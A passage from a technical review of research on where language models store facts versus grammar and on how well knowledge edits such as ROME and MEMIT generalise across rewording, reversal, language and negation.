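(a · o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the attention heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that combines them. The trained vector b determines what the edit adds, and a determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set b to zero for all the others.

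With this stronger method, training corrections for the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training them for all the heads at once, and so did training them for many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of these also matched the result for all the heads. None of the five had a particularly accurate classifier. If the same proportion held throughout the model, about 200 heads could each control truthfulness on their own, although a sample of 24 allows only a rough estimate.

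The edits may be less local than they sound, because the restriction applies to b but not to a. The strength of an edit at one head can therefore depend on the outputs of the other heads in its layer. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. CounterFact's tests also compare such probabilities, so the choice of location might matter a little more for the usual measures of a factual edit than for free text.

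Wang and Veitch draw the general conclusion that successful edits alone cannot provide evidence of where a model represents something. Their experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and a tendency to answer truthfully may be spread more widely through a model than a fact such as the capital of Canada. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can be small, local and almost as effective as possible at a place with no special connection to the behaviour. Anyone who uses a successful edit as evidence of location therefore needs to show that an equally strong edit elsewhere would have failed.

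### Different neurons for different wordings

The experiments so far are based on the assumption that a fact has a location, even if edits are a poor way to find it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (*Knowledge Localization*, 2024) tested whether a fact keeps the same knowledge neurons when the prompt changes. For each of 27,610 facts, they used several prompts and looked for the neurons for each prompt separately in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b.

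Chen and colleagues' consistency score for a fact is the number of neurons that appear for more than one prompt, divided by the number that appear for any prompt. Suppose three prompts about Canada's capital lead to the neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}. Only one of the eight neurons, neuron 1, appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. They counted a fact as consistent if it scored above 0.1, so this fact would pass even though no neuron appears for all three prompts.

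Many facts failed even this lenient test. The table shows the proportion that three attribution methods all classed as inconsistent, and what happened when Chen and colleagues tried to erase inconsistent facts by setting the weights of the facts' neurons to zero. Generality scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Inconsistent facts | Generality, neurons for one wording | Generality, neurons for all wordings | Rise in perplexity, neurons for all wordings |
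|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 202% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 150% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected the other wordings. For consistent facts, the same procedure gave generality scores of 0.30 to 0.47. Erasing the neurons for every wording affected more of the prompts but damaged the model, though some of the damage may come from changing many more weights.

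Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that most prompts share, so their small groups of neurons leave out the variation that Chen and colleagues measured. Attribution methods make errors, though, so some of this variation may come from them rather than from the model. Counting any neuron that appears twice reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Query localisation

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called query localisation. They suggest that, for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons are tied to a particular query rather than to the fact. A model may therefore use different neurons to complete "The capital of Canada is" and "Canada's capital is" with "Ottawa". They also propose that attention selects which neurons become active for a given query.

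To test the second part, they suppressed the attention scores that were unusually high for a query. The activations of that query's knowledge neurons fell, and the correct answer became less probable. Randomly chosen neurons and the neurons for other wordings changed little. This shows that the neurons depend on attention, but it is weaker evidence that attention selects among stored items. An MLP layer works on information that attention has gathered, so almost any account would predict that blocking the most important part of that information would probably weaken the neurons that respond to it.

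If the first part is right, editing the neurons found for one query changes the fact only in that query's wording. This supports Niu and colleagues' view that MLP weights store patterns of token expression. It would also mean that searching for a fact's neurons can't separate the fact from its phrasing, because the search will return neurons for a combination of the two.

However, different neurons can have the same effect. Two neurons that respond to different wordings might both add a vector that represents Ottawa, and later layers could then use that vector in the same way. The model would then have a single representation of the fact that either wording could activate. A consistency score based on which neurons are active would not detect that shared representation.

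Another of Chen and colleagues' own results suggests that wordings share more than the scores imply. They tried choosing neurons by

0.7μ − 0.3σ

where μ is a neuron's average attribution score across the wordings of a question and σ is the standard deviation. A neuron that scores 0.5 for both of two wordings gets 0.35, while one that scores 1 for the first and 0 for the second gets only 0.20. When they erased inconsistent facts from LLaMA3-8b using neurons chosen in this way, generality rose from 0.04 to 0.30 and perplexity increased by only 9%. If each wording had its own neurons and nothing else, there would have been no shared neurons for this method to find.

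### What would be better evidence

A successful edit shows that a change at one place can make the model give a new answer, but not that the model used that place to produce the old answer, or that it uses the same place for everything else the method can change. This limits both the case for a shared mechanism and the claim that ROME's success proves that a fact was stored in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues' evidence about where a model stores facts has to come from their tracing experiments. Their edits carry over to paraphrases and leave neighbouring subjects unaffected, which is evidence of how far the new association reaches, not of where the old one was stored.

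Researchers could improve on this by repeating each edit at random locations and searching just as hard for the best edit there. If edits to grammar and facts succeeded at the same few locations and failed everywhere else, that would be evidence for a shared mechanism.

Researchers can also swap activations between prompts instead of writing in a new answer, as Yao and colleagues did for agreement. If activations from "The capital of Italy is" make the model answer "Rome" after "The capital of Canada is", they carried information that the model had computed itself. Researchers could then test whether swapping activations in the same components also changes the choice between "is" and "are". Such swaps can mislead too. Wang and Veitch cite research in which replacing part of an activation may have worked through a normally dormant pathway. It would therefore help to switch the components off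 as well and check that the model loses the ability in question and little else.

Finding separate neurons for a fact and a grammatical rule would be evidence of separate mechanisms only if two wordings of the same fact shared many more neurons than the fact and the rule do. In LLaMA3-8b, most facts had so few neurons in common across wordings that finding no overlap between a fact and a rule of agreement would mean very little.

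## Whether facts and grammar use separate parts of the model

Niu and colleagues found facts and grammar in the same layers of BERT, but neither that finding nor a successful edit shows whether the two share components. Some researchers have therefore looked directly for the components the model uses for each.

"Separate" could mean several things. Facts and grammar might have no components in common. They might share many components, with some mattering much more to one than to the other. Developers might also be able to train a model to keep facts out of the weights that process language, although doing so would not show that ordinary models have this separation.

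### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues searched five models of 2 to 8 billion weights for circuits, small parts of a model's computation that can reproduce its behaviour on a task on their own. They studied five tasks that test formal competence (getting the form of language right) and five that test functional competence (using language in the world).

The formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing between "he" and "she", forming plurals of invented words, naming a category, such as "flower" for roses, and choosing between "never" and "ever" after phrases such as "The customer that the managers liked has". Among the functional tasks, only naming a country's capital clearly requires the model to recall a particular fact. Three others test whether it can keep track of a situation: who receives an object, which object is in a box, and what colour an object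 is. In the remaining task, the model is given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1842 to "18" and has to complete the second year with a number above 42.

Hanna and colleagues describe a model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Edges run from each node to later ones, because later nodes receive what it adds to the hidden state. To test a proposed circuit for agreement, the researchers run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but give every edge outside the circuit the activations from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit includes everything important, the model should still prefer "are". They call the result the circuit's faithfulness:

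F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the model's normal performance, m₀ is its performance when all activations come from the altered sentence, and m_C is its performance when the circuit has the original activations and everything else has the altered ones. Suppose plural verbs are normally 60 percentage points more probable than singular ones, and 60 points less probable after the altered sentence. If plural verbs are 42 points more probable when only the circuit has the original activations, the circuit's faithfulness is (42 + 60) / (60 + 60), or 0.85.

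Testing the edges one by one would require a separate run of the model for each. The researchers instead estimate an edge's effect as

effect ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇m

where z and z′ are the sending node's activations on the original and altered sentences, and ∇m is how steeply performance responds to changes at the receiving node. They measure this slope at several points between the two sentences, much as Dai and colleagues did for single neurons. They then take the edges with the largest estimated effects, whether helpful or harmful, and look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges and the one for the colour task 3.00%.

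### Shared edges and shared abilities

One way to compare two circuits is by overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Another is cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on one task that a different task's circuit can reproduce. The table gives the medians that Hanna and colleagues found.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
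|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

The last row has two values for faithfulness because a formal circuit can attempt a functional task or the other way round.

The overlaps between circuits give little sign of a distinct region for grammar, since two formal tasks share only slightly more edges than a formal and a functional task do. The overlaps also count against complete separation, because nearly all of them were significantly above chance. Two circuits that each contained a random 2% of the edges would have an expected overlap of about 0.01. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a given capital belongs to. The three tasks about situations had an average overlap of 0.27.

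Low overlap between two circuits can partly reflect a difference in their sizes. At their average sizes, the circuits for agreement and colours could not have an overlap above 0.24, even if the larger contained all of the smaller.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether functional tasks share edges with formal ones simply because their prompts are in English, so that the model has to process grammar before it can answer. They found that functional circuits generally do not contain the formal ones. They also added two tasks without sentences, which were arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =" (tested only in Llama-3), and repeating the last of four random tokens. These tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks, so reading English does not account for most of the sharing.

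Cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds of task more clearly. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. Naming capitals and the reverse task formed another group, separate from both the formal tasks and the other functional ones. By this measure, recalling a capital differs from both getting the grammar right and keeping track of who has what. When the researchers repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole nodes and of single neurons, the formal tasks grouped together even more clearly.

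Faithfulness scores are low even within a group. In the agreement example, a faithfulness of 0.11 would move the difference between plural and singular verbs from −60 points to about −47, so the model would still choose the wrong form. A typical formal circuit therefore cannot perform another formal task, though it comes a little closer than a functional circuit does.

### Why the two measures disagree

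Overlap counts every edge equally, whereas cross-task faithfulness depends on how much each edge contributes. Suppose two circuits have ten edges each and share two of them, which gives an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. If the edges' contributions add up, the first circuit will score about 0.6 on the second task when the shared edges account for 60% of the performance on that task, but only about 0.02 when they account for 2%. Two circuits may also share most of their edges and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks one edge that the other's task requires.

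Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of whether two tasks use similar mechanisms because it accounts for the importance of the components. Ideally they would weight each shared edge by its effect, but their method ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects. They acknowledge that a circuit can score well on cross-task faithfulness by leaving out components that work against the right answer. They used only one threshold, 0.85, and say that another might change the results.

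Their preference seems right for asking whether facts and grammar depend on the same important steps, but the choice of tasks may exaggerate the division. In the three tasks about situations, the answer is always a word from the prompt, so the model can partly solve them by copying. The task of repeating a random token, which requires only copying, overlapped slightly more with these three tasks and the one about roses than with the rest. Some of what the functional tasks share may therefore be copying, which has little to do with facts.

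The results support partial specialisation, but capitals are the only encyclopedic facts in the comparison. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) covers more kinds of relation, but it treats linguistic and factual items alike and doesn't test whether they differ.

### The MLP layers that every task uses

In Hanna and colleagues' main analysis, every circuit included every MLP layer. Most of the edges shared by all the circuits connected one MLP layer to another, and these edges ran through the whole depth of the model, not just the early layers that prepare the input. When the researchers excluded this "MLP backbone", the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10. Overlap is a ratio, so it can stay almost the same when the number of shared edges and the total number both fall.

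ROME, MEMIT and most related methods write to MLP layers. Grammatical agreement seems to use all of these layers, so an editor cannot protect it by choosing which one to edit.

Still, a layer contains thousands of neurons, and Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits' neurons. An edit to a shared layer can damage grammar, but it can spare grammar if it changes the layer's output only for hidden states connected with the fact. For ROME, this means that the keys the model produces when it chooses a verb or determiner must not resemble the key for the edited subject.

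### Grammar as a collection of parts

Asking whether facts are separate from grammar assumes that grammar is one thing inside the model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this by comparing the 1% of units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical constructions. As described earlier, setting these units to zero did more harm than setting random units to zero.

The units for a single construction were stable. When the researchers identified them separately from two halves of the sentences, between 63% and 95% of the units appeared in both sets, depending on the construction. The overlap between different constructions varied far more. Pairs of constructions that test determiner-noun agreement shared 68.91% of their units on average, and pairs that test subject-verb agreement shared 40.29%. Pairs that test quantifiers shared only 2.14%, less than the 3.02% that quantifier constructions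 shared with constructions from other areas of grammar. Two random sets would share 1%.

None of the models had a unit in the top 1% for all 67 constructions. The most general unit, in a Gemma model, was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose units for syntax, although agreement forms a real category. This is consistent with the low overlap Hanna and colleagues found between formal tasks.

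The two groups use different methods, and Hanna and colleagues criticise an earlier study that used a method much like that of Kryvosheieva and colleagues. A few neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation may select these neurons because of their size, and setting them to zero can disrupt the whole model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran two checks that bear on this objection. First, they divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and searched for units that distinguished them. If unusually large units dominated the results, the same ones should have kept appearing, but the overlap was only 1.03%, almost exactly chance. Second, they set units to their average activations instead of zero, and this again did more harm than doing the same to random units.

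One study found that the units a model uses for grammatical agreement depend partly on the language. In the Gemma model, constructions that test agreement in English and Russian shared 9.99% of their units on average, while those in English and Chinese shared 2.22%. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement (a correlation of 0.46).

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical constructions with each other and did not look for units that respond to facts, so their results cannot show whether agreement and facts about capital cities use different units. Some areas of grammar share almost no units, so a small overlap between capitals and agreement would not by itself distinguish facts from grammar. The overlap would have to be smaller than is usual between two areas of grammar.

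### Removing chosen facts from the weights

The strongest case for separability comes from attempts to remove facts and keep everything else. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for small sets of weights that a GPT-2 model needs in order to express particular facts. Their method learns a mask that marks each weight in the upper half of the layers as kept or removed, leaving out a few types such as biases. It minimises

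L = λ₁ · L_target + λ₂ · L_other + λ₃ · L_text + λ₄ · L_size

The first term is small when the model gives every token the same probability of completing the target facts. The next two keep its predictions for other facts and for Wikipedia text close to those of the original model. The last favours removing few weights. The λs set the balance between the terms.

Bayazit and colleagues chose ten sets of 11 to 40 triples. Seven sets came from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The other three, about fruit, the sun and swimming, came from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. The table shows the results for the WordNet sets in the smallest GPT-2. The first row gives the original perplexity, and the other rows give the change from it.

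| Removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Selected weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Selected neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The selected weights made up 1.4% of those the mask could remove. Without them, the model became far worse at the target facts and hardly changed otherwise. The effect carried over to 20 other phrasings of the relations, so the method had suppressed more than one wording. When Bayazit and colleagues removed whole neurons instead, this harmed the model's performance on other facts more than removing random neurons did. They suggest that single weights can be more specific than neurons, because each neuron contributes to several things at once.

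When the researchers repeated the search for the same facts from different random starting points, the resulting sets had only 3% to 4% of their weights in common. Removing three such sets together raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of 1,984, compared with 379 for one set. Many different sets of weights can apparently make the model fail on the same facts, so finding one such set does not show that the model keeps the facts there. Wang and Veitch similarly found many places where an edit could control truthfulness.

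The search also avoided damage to language because its objective included a term for ordinary text. Without that term, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 25.9 instead of 0.5. The upper layers therefore contain some weights that affect both the target facts and ordinary text, and enough other weights to suppress the facts without much harm. This again looks like partial specialisation.

The WordNet triples are also a poor test of the boundary between facts and language. All of them state categories, as in "A house is a building", and Hanna and colleagues classify the similar sentence about roses and flowers as formal competence. Some of what Bayazit and colleagues removed could therefore be the meanings of words. Their ConceptNet sets avoid some of this problem and gave a similar result, with perplexity rising by 636.4 on average for the target facts and by 0.2 for ordinary text.

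The main experiments used perplexity on Wikipedia text as the only check on language in general and did not test grammar separately. Perplexity rose from 37.7 to 38.2, about 1.3%, after the WordNet facts were removed. It rose by a similar amount, about 1.2%, in the earlier example of a model whose plural determiners had become ten times less probable. The main experiments could therefore have missed a loss confined to one construction, although there is no reason to think that one occurred.

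### Removing what few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the parts of a weight matrix that matter for many texts from the parts that matter for only a few. They did not choose any facts to remove.

Their criterion is the curvature of the loss, the quantity a model is trained to minimise. If moving the weights a small distance d in some direction raises the loss by ½cd², then c is the curvature in that direction. For a single memorised passage, the curvature can be very high in the directions needed to recite it. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts mostly removes these peaks. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an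 average of 1. Low average curvature can therefore be a sign that a direction serves a narrow purpose.

The full table of curvatures is too large to compute for a language model, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation. They find the main directions v of the activations entering a matrix W and the main directions u of the gradients at its output, and write the matrix as

W = Σ C(i, j) · u(i) v(j)ᵀ

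Each term in this sum has an approximate curvature of λ(i) · μ(j), where λ and μ measure the strength of the two directions. The researchers keep the terms with the highest curvature until these make up a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest. For example, if the λs are 3 and 1 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total requires only the first term.

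They applied this 60% threshold to two matrices in each of three MLP layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. The table shows how much of the model's original performance remained.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

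The most useful result here is that the model answered factual questions almost as well as before when the prompt included a relevant text, but did worse when the answer had to come from its weights. It could therefore still understand a question, find the answer in a text and state it. In one math problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, but made an arithmetic error, adding 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

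However, the edit barely affected common relations, such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% from its original level. Merullo and colleagues had only an approximate measure of how common each relation was, but the pattern suggests that the method separates widely used from narrowly used information. If so, it may group frequent facts with frequent grammar, and rare forms such as the plural "oxen" might be as vulnerable as a rarely mentioned chief executive. Testing such forms would show whether the type of information matters or only how often the model uses it.

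Merullo and colleagues report no test of grammar in their main results. Perplexity on ordinary text rose 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, which could reflect some grammatical damage as well as lost facts. They saw none of the dropped function words that other methods of simplifying weight matrices can cause, but they looked at only 20 generated samples per method. They caution that directions with low curvature could contain precise, complex mechanisms as well as memorised material.

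### Models trained with a separate store of facts

The remaining approach tries to prevent facts and grammar from mixing in the model in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models on Wikipedia text together with a database of 54.6 million facts. Another language model had marked where in the text a fact could come from the database. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for instance, the model learns to write a query for the date, and the database supplies "August 15th, 1769". The training loss excludes the tokens that the database returns, so training does not directly reward the model for predicting them from its own weights.

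Zhao and colleagues switched off the database to find out how much the weights still contained. The table compares a model of 382 million weights with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same articles. Biographies are scored by the percentage of generated claims that a trusted source supports, and incomplete statements by the percentage for which the right answer appears among the first five words.

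| Model | Biographies | Incomplete statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Model with database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Same model, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

Without the database, the model lost its advantage on biographies and scored slightly below the ordinary model, which itself knew little. On incomplete statements, it kept about three quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of these answers may be guesses, since a prompt such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" limits the likely next words. But the score may also understate what the weights store, because a model that has learned to look facts up may do worse when it can't. Zhao and colleagues say that some factual knowledge remains.

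A test with invented authors gives clearer evidence, because a model cannot already have learned about them. The loss on the answers fell quickly in ordinary training but stayed high when the answers were left out of the training loss. Removing some of the authors from the database made the model forget them without lowering its performance on other questions.

The model seems to have kept its general ability to use language. It predicted held-out Wikipedia text better than the ordinary model did and matched it on five standard tests of language understanding. Zhao and colleagues describe these tests as a sanity check, and their main results don't include a separate score for grammar.

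The division they impose is also narrower than one between facts and language. The database contains specific facts about named things, such as Napoleon's date of birth. General knowledge, such as that Napoleon must have had a mother, stays in the weights along with grammar. The researchers chose this division because general knowledge is useful in many contexts and a date of birth in only a few. It resembles the division Merullo and colleagues found in an ordinary model, except that here the training data determine where it falls.

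Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later made the approach more flexible in *Co-LMLM* by replacing written queries with vectors, so that a model no longer has to express each request as a named entity and relation. They report that a version with 360 million weights predicts text better than models trained on 40 times as much data, and roughly matches the widely used GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions. These scores measure how well a small model can use an external store, not how few facts its weights contain or whether its grammar is as good as an ordinary model's.

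In a model of this kind, an editor could replace Ottawa with Rome in the database without changing any weights. The edit could not damage grammatical agreement, however the model implemented it. But if training had also left a strong association between Canada and Ottawa in the weights, the model could still answer "Ottawa" whenever it failed to query the database.

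## Whether a factual edit survives a change of wording or language

If an edit changes a fact, the new answer should appear in every expression of that fact and nowhere else. Suppose a model now completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". It may give this answer only after those exact words, whenever someone asks for Canada's capital, or in any sentence about Canada. The model passes the reliability test in all three cases, because that test checks only the edited prompt.

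*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of identifiability. An edit raises the probability of one string, but the editing data barely constrain how the model continues other prompts. Many different models therefore fit the edit equally well. Which one the edit produces depends on the original model and on details of the method, such as the layer it changes.

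### Reworded questions

The mildest change is to reword the prompt but keep the subject and the answer, as in "Canada's capital is". By Meng and colleagues' lenient criterion, ROME succeeded on 96.4% of such paraphrases. *The Mirage of Model Editing* instead measured the share of tokens in the model's answer that matched the new answer. For ROME edits to a Llama-2 chat model, the average on CounterFact was 99.6% for the edited prompts and 45.2% for paraphrases.

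The same study tested edits on QAEdit, its collection of 19,249 ordinary questions from three existing datasets. Each edit corrects an answer that the model originally got wrong. For example, one edit uses the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". The edited models wrote their answers freely, and another language model judged them. In the Llama-2 chat model, six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy on the edited questions, compared with about 96% under the usual test conditions. ROME reached 58.5% on the edited questions and 41.1% on paraphrases.

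Most of the loss already appears on the edited question, so it has little to do with rewording. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 95.4% when the experimenters cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, but 47.8% when the model could write until it stopped by itself. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. This is a serious fault, but it could occur whether the model had learned a fact or a habit of producing a name.

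With the cut-off in place, adding a task instruction before the edited question lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 78.3%. Under the realistic conditions, paraphrasing a QAEdit question lowered its score by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. An edit to the fact itself should not depend this much on an instruction or a rewording, although most of the successful edits still worked after these changes.

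### Other words for the subject and the answer

Niu and colleagues proposed two stricter tests and applied them to ROME. The first, synonymous invariance, keeps the fact the same but changes a word in it. They edited people's fields of work in the model and then asked it for their occupations. If an edit changes the field of the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. The second test reverses the statement. The table gives the percentage of successes.

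| Model | Edited fact | Edited prompt | Changed form | Success on changed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82 | Occupation | 52.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | City is the capital of a country | 96.37 | Reversed | 23.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | Country has a city as its capital | 99.79 | Reversed | 25.17 |
| LLaMA-2 | Field of work | 100 | Occupation | 58.36 |
| LLaMA-2 | City is the capital of a country | 100 | Reversed | 33.40 |
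| LLaMA-2 | Country has a city as its capital | 100 | Reversed | 33.64 |

ROME's objective made "linguistics" probable, and in roughly half the cases the change extended to the related occupation, such as "linguist". Some of these successes may come from spelling, since the two words begin with the same letters and may share a token. Some failures may occur because the model can't reliably name the occupation that goes with a field, even for people whose facts were never edited. To separate these explanations, one would compare the edited model's scores with how often the unedited model gives the right occupation for people whose field it knows.

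Niu and colleagues also give an example in which the subject is reworded. They edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain" or "odontalgia", the model still answered "dentist". Someone who believed that lawyers treat toothache would say the same about tooth pain, so the edit looks like a link between two words. But this is a single example, and its subject is a common noun, whereas ROME's designers tested it mainly on named people, places and things.

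*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports a larger test with names, and the result is different. The test measured how often edits to GPT-J carried over when the prompt used another name for the same subject, as "Holland" might replace "the Netherlands". After ROME edits, the model gave the new answer for 99.2% of the edited prompts and 74.1% of the prompts with other names. Before any edit, it gave that answer for 21.7% of the prompts with other names. Some of these names probably share a word with the original, which would make the test easier, but the result still counts against the idea that ROME only links particular tokens. A model may well produce similar hidden states for two names of the same thing, in which case an edit written for one name will also affect the other.

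### Reversed statements

If an edit changes Canada's capital to Rome, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", because each country normally has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. Niu and colleagues call this bijective symmetry. After the edit, however, GPT-2 XL continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and it continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government".

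The answer "Italy" is not clearly a mistake. The edit made no claim about Italy, so Rome would now be the capital of two countries. The continuation about Ottawa is a clearer failure because it contradicts the new fact.

Unedited models have trouble with reversed statements too. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on "A is B" generally fail to learn "B is A". GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of questions that named the parent and asked for the child. ROME also learns from a statement in one direction, so failing the symmetry test does not distinguish an edit from a fact that a model learned through ordinary training.

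The test can still show that an edit is weaker than the fact it replaced. GPT-2 XL could connect Canada and Ottawa in both directions, probably because its training text contained both. After the edit, it connected Canada and Rome in only one direction.

ROME's design helps explain this. Its edit takes effect when the layer receives a key similar to the one for "Canada", but "Canada" has not yet appeared in "Rome is the capital of". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) tested whether the problem disappears in diffusion language models, which do not read from left to right but fill in blanks anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides.

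Although LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B read text in both directions, editing a fact in the forward direction barely changed their accuracy on reversed questions, which went from 22.4% to 22.5% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 20.1% in Dream-7B. Accuracy rose to 63.2% and 83.6%, respectively, when the researchers added a separate edit for the reverse direction and fitted both edits to varied versions of the statement with some words hidden.

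Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly prompts activated an edit, using the kind of similarity score that determines how far a ROME update reaches. A score of 1 means that the full change applies. In LLaDA-8B, reversed questions averaged only 0.08 after a forward edit and 0.61 after the complete procedure. The forward edit had failed mainly because reversed questions hardly activated it. But the complete procedure needed a separate value for each direction, so one could describe the result as two associations that happen to agree. If the reversal curse is general, much of what a model learns in ordinary training may have the same structure.

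### Other languages

The tests above use English prompts. Translating a sentence changes nearly every token but not the fact it expresses, so testing an edit in other languages should be a good way to tell whether it changed the model's knowledge or only a link between words.

A French prompt could activate an edit through spelling alone, because "Canada" and "Rome" are spelled the same in French and English. German would be a stricter test, because the names are "Kanada" and "Rom". If the edited model completed a German sentence with "Rom", the edit would have carried over to a word that was not in its training objective. If the model instead put the English word "Rome" into the German sentence, this would be strong evidence that the edit had attached a particular string to Canada.

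An edit can carry over from one language to another only if the model has representations that the languages share. Dumas and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such representations in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave models word-translation prompts and replaced some activations in one run with activations from another, a technique called activation patching. They could change the concept that the model expressed without changing the output language, or vice versa. Replacing the activations with an average over several languages improved the translations, which suggests that the models represent at least some concepts in a form that is not specific to one language.

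An edit that used such a representation could change a fact in every language the model can use. But these experiments concern the meanings of single words, not relations such as being a country's capital, and patching affects only one run of the model. They show that a concept can be changed separately from the language it is expressed in, but not that ROME's updates do this.

### Negated statements

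Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models on negated prompts. In their example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model still answered "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which contradicts the edit. The researchers tested nine editing methods on four datasets and two models, and every method failed in this way.

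They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to an input, such as an image, so that a classifier mislabels it. Both procedures search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. An editing method has examples where the model should answer "English" but none where it shouldn't, so nothing in the search favours a change that depends on the meaning of the whole sentence.

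However, failing on a negated prompt doesn't by itself show that an edited fact differs from a learned one. Most of these methods write the new vector at the subject's last token, before the model has processed "is" or "is not". An unedited model also processes the name before the negation, so in both cases later layers have to account for "not". If unedited models continue "is not" with "French" about as often as edited ones continue it with "English", the edited fact behaves like any other. If unedited models rarely make this mistake, the edit has created a link that overrides the rest of the sentence.

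A second experiment avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues used a negated sentence for the edit itself, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then tested the model on the plain prompt. The original model answered "French", and learning that her language is not English gives no reason to change that answer. Yet the edited model answered "English". The edit had linked her name to the word "English" regardless of what the sentence claimed, which is the most direct evidence of a link between tokens in any of the experiments on wording.

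The researchers also asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. All the methods did considerably worse on these questions than when the expected answer was the new word itself. This fits the same explanation, although a model may also favour "true" or "false" for other reasons. The strength of the comparison depends on the two kinds of question being about equally difficult, as Liu and colleagues believe they are.

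### Prompts and masks that bring back the old answer

Some changes to a prompt bring back the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit superficial if the model passes the usual tests but returns to its original answer when the prompt contains text designed to elicit it. Models edited with various methods scored almost perfectly on the usual tests and still showed this weakness. The paper traces the weakness partly to the hidden state at the subject's last token in earlier layers, and partly to certain attention heads in later layers. The information behind the old answer must therefore still be available in the model.

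In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) recovered old answers without changing the prompt. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit thousands of CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. For each combination of method and model, they trained a single mask that sets some weights in an edited layer to zero. They trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one, remove few weights, and keep the model's other predictions close to those of the original.

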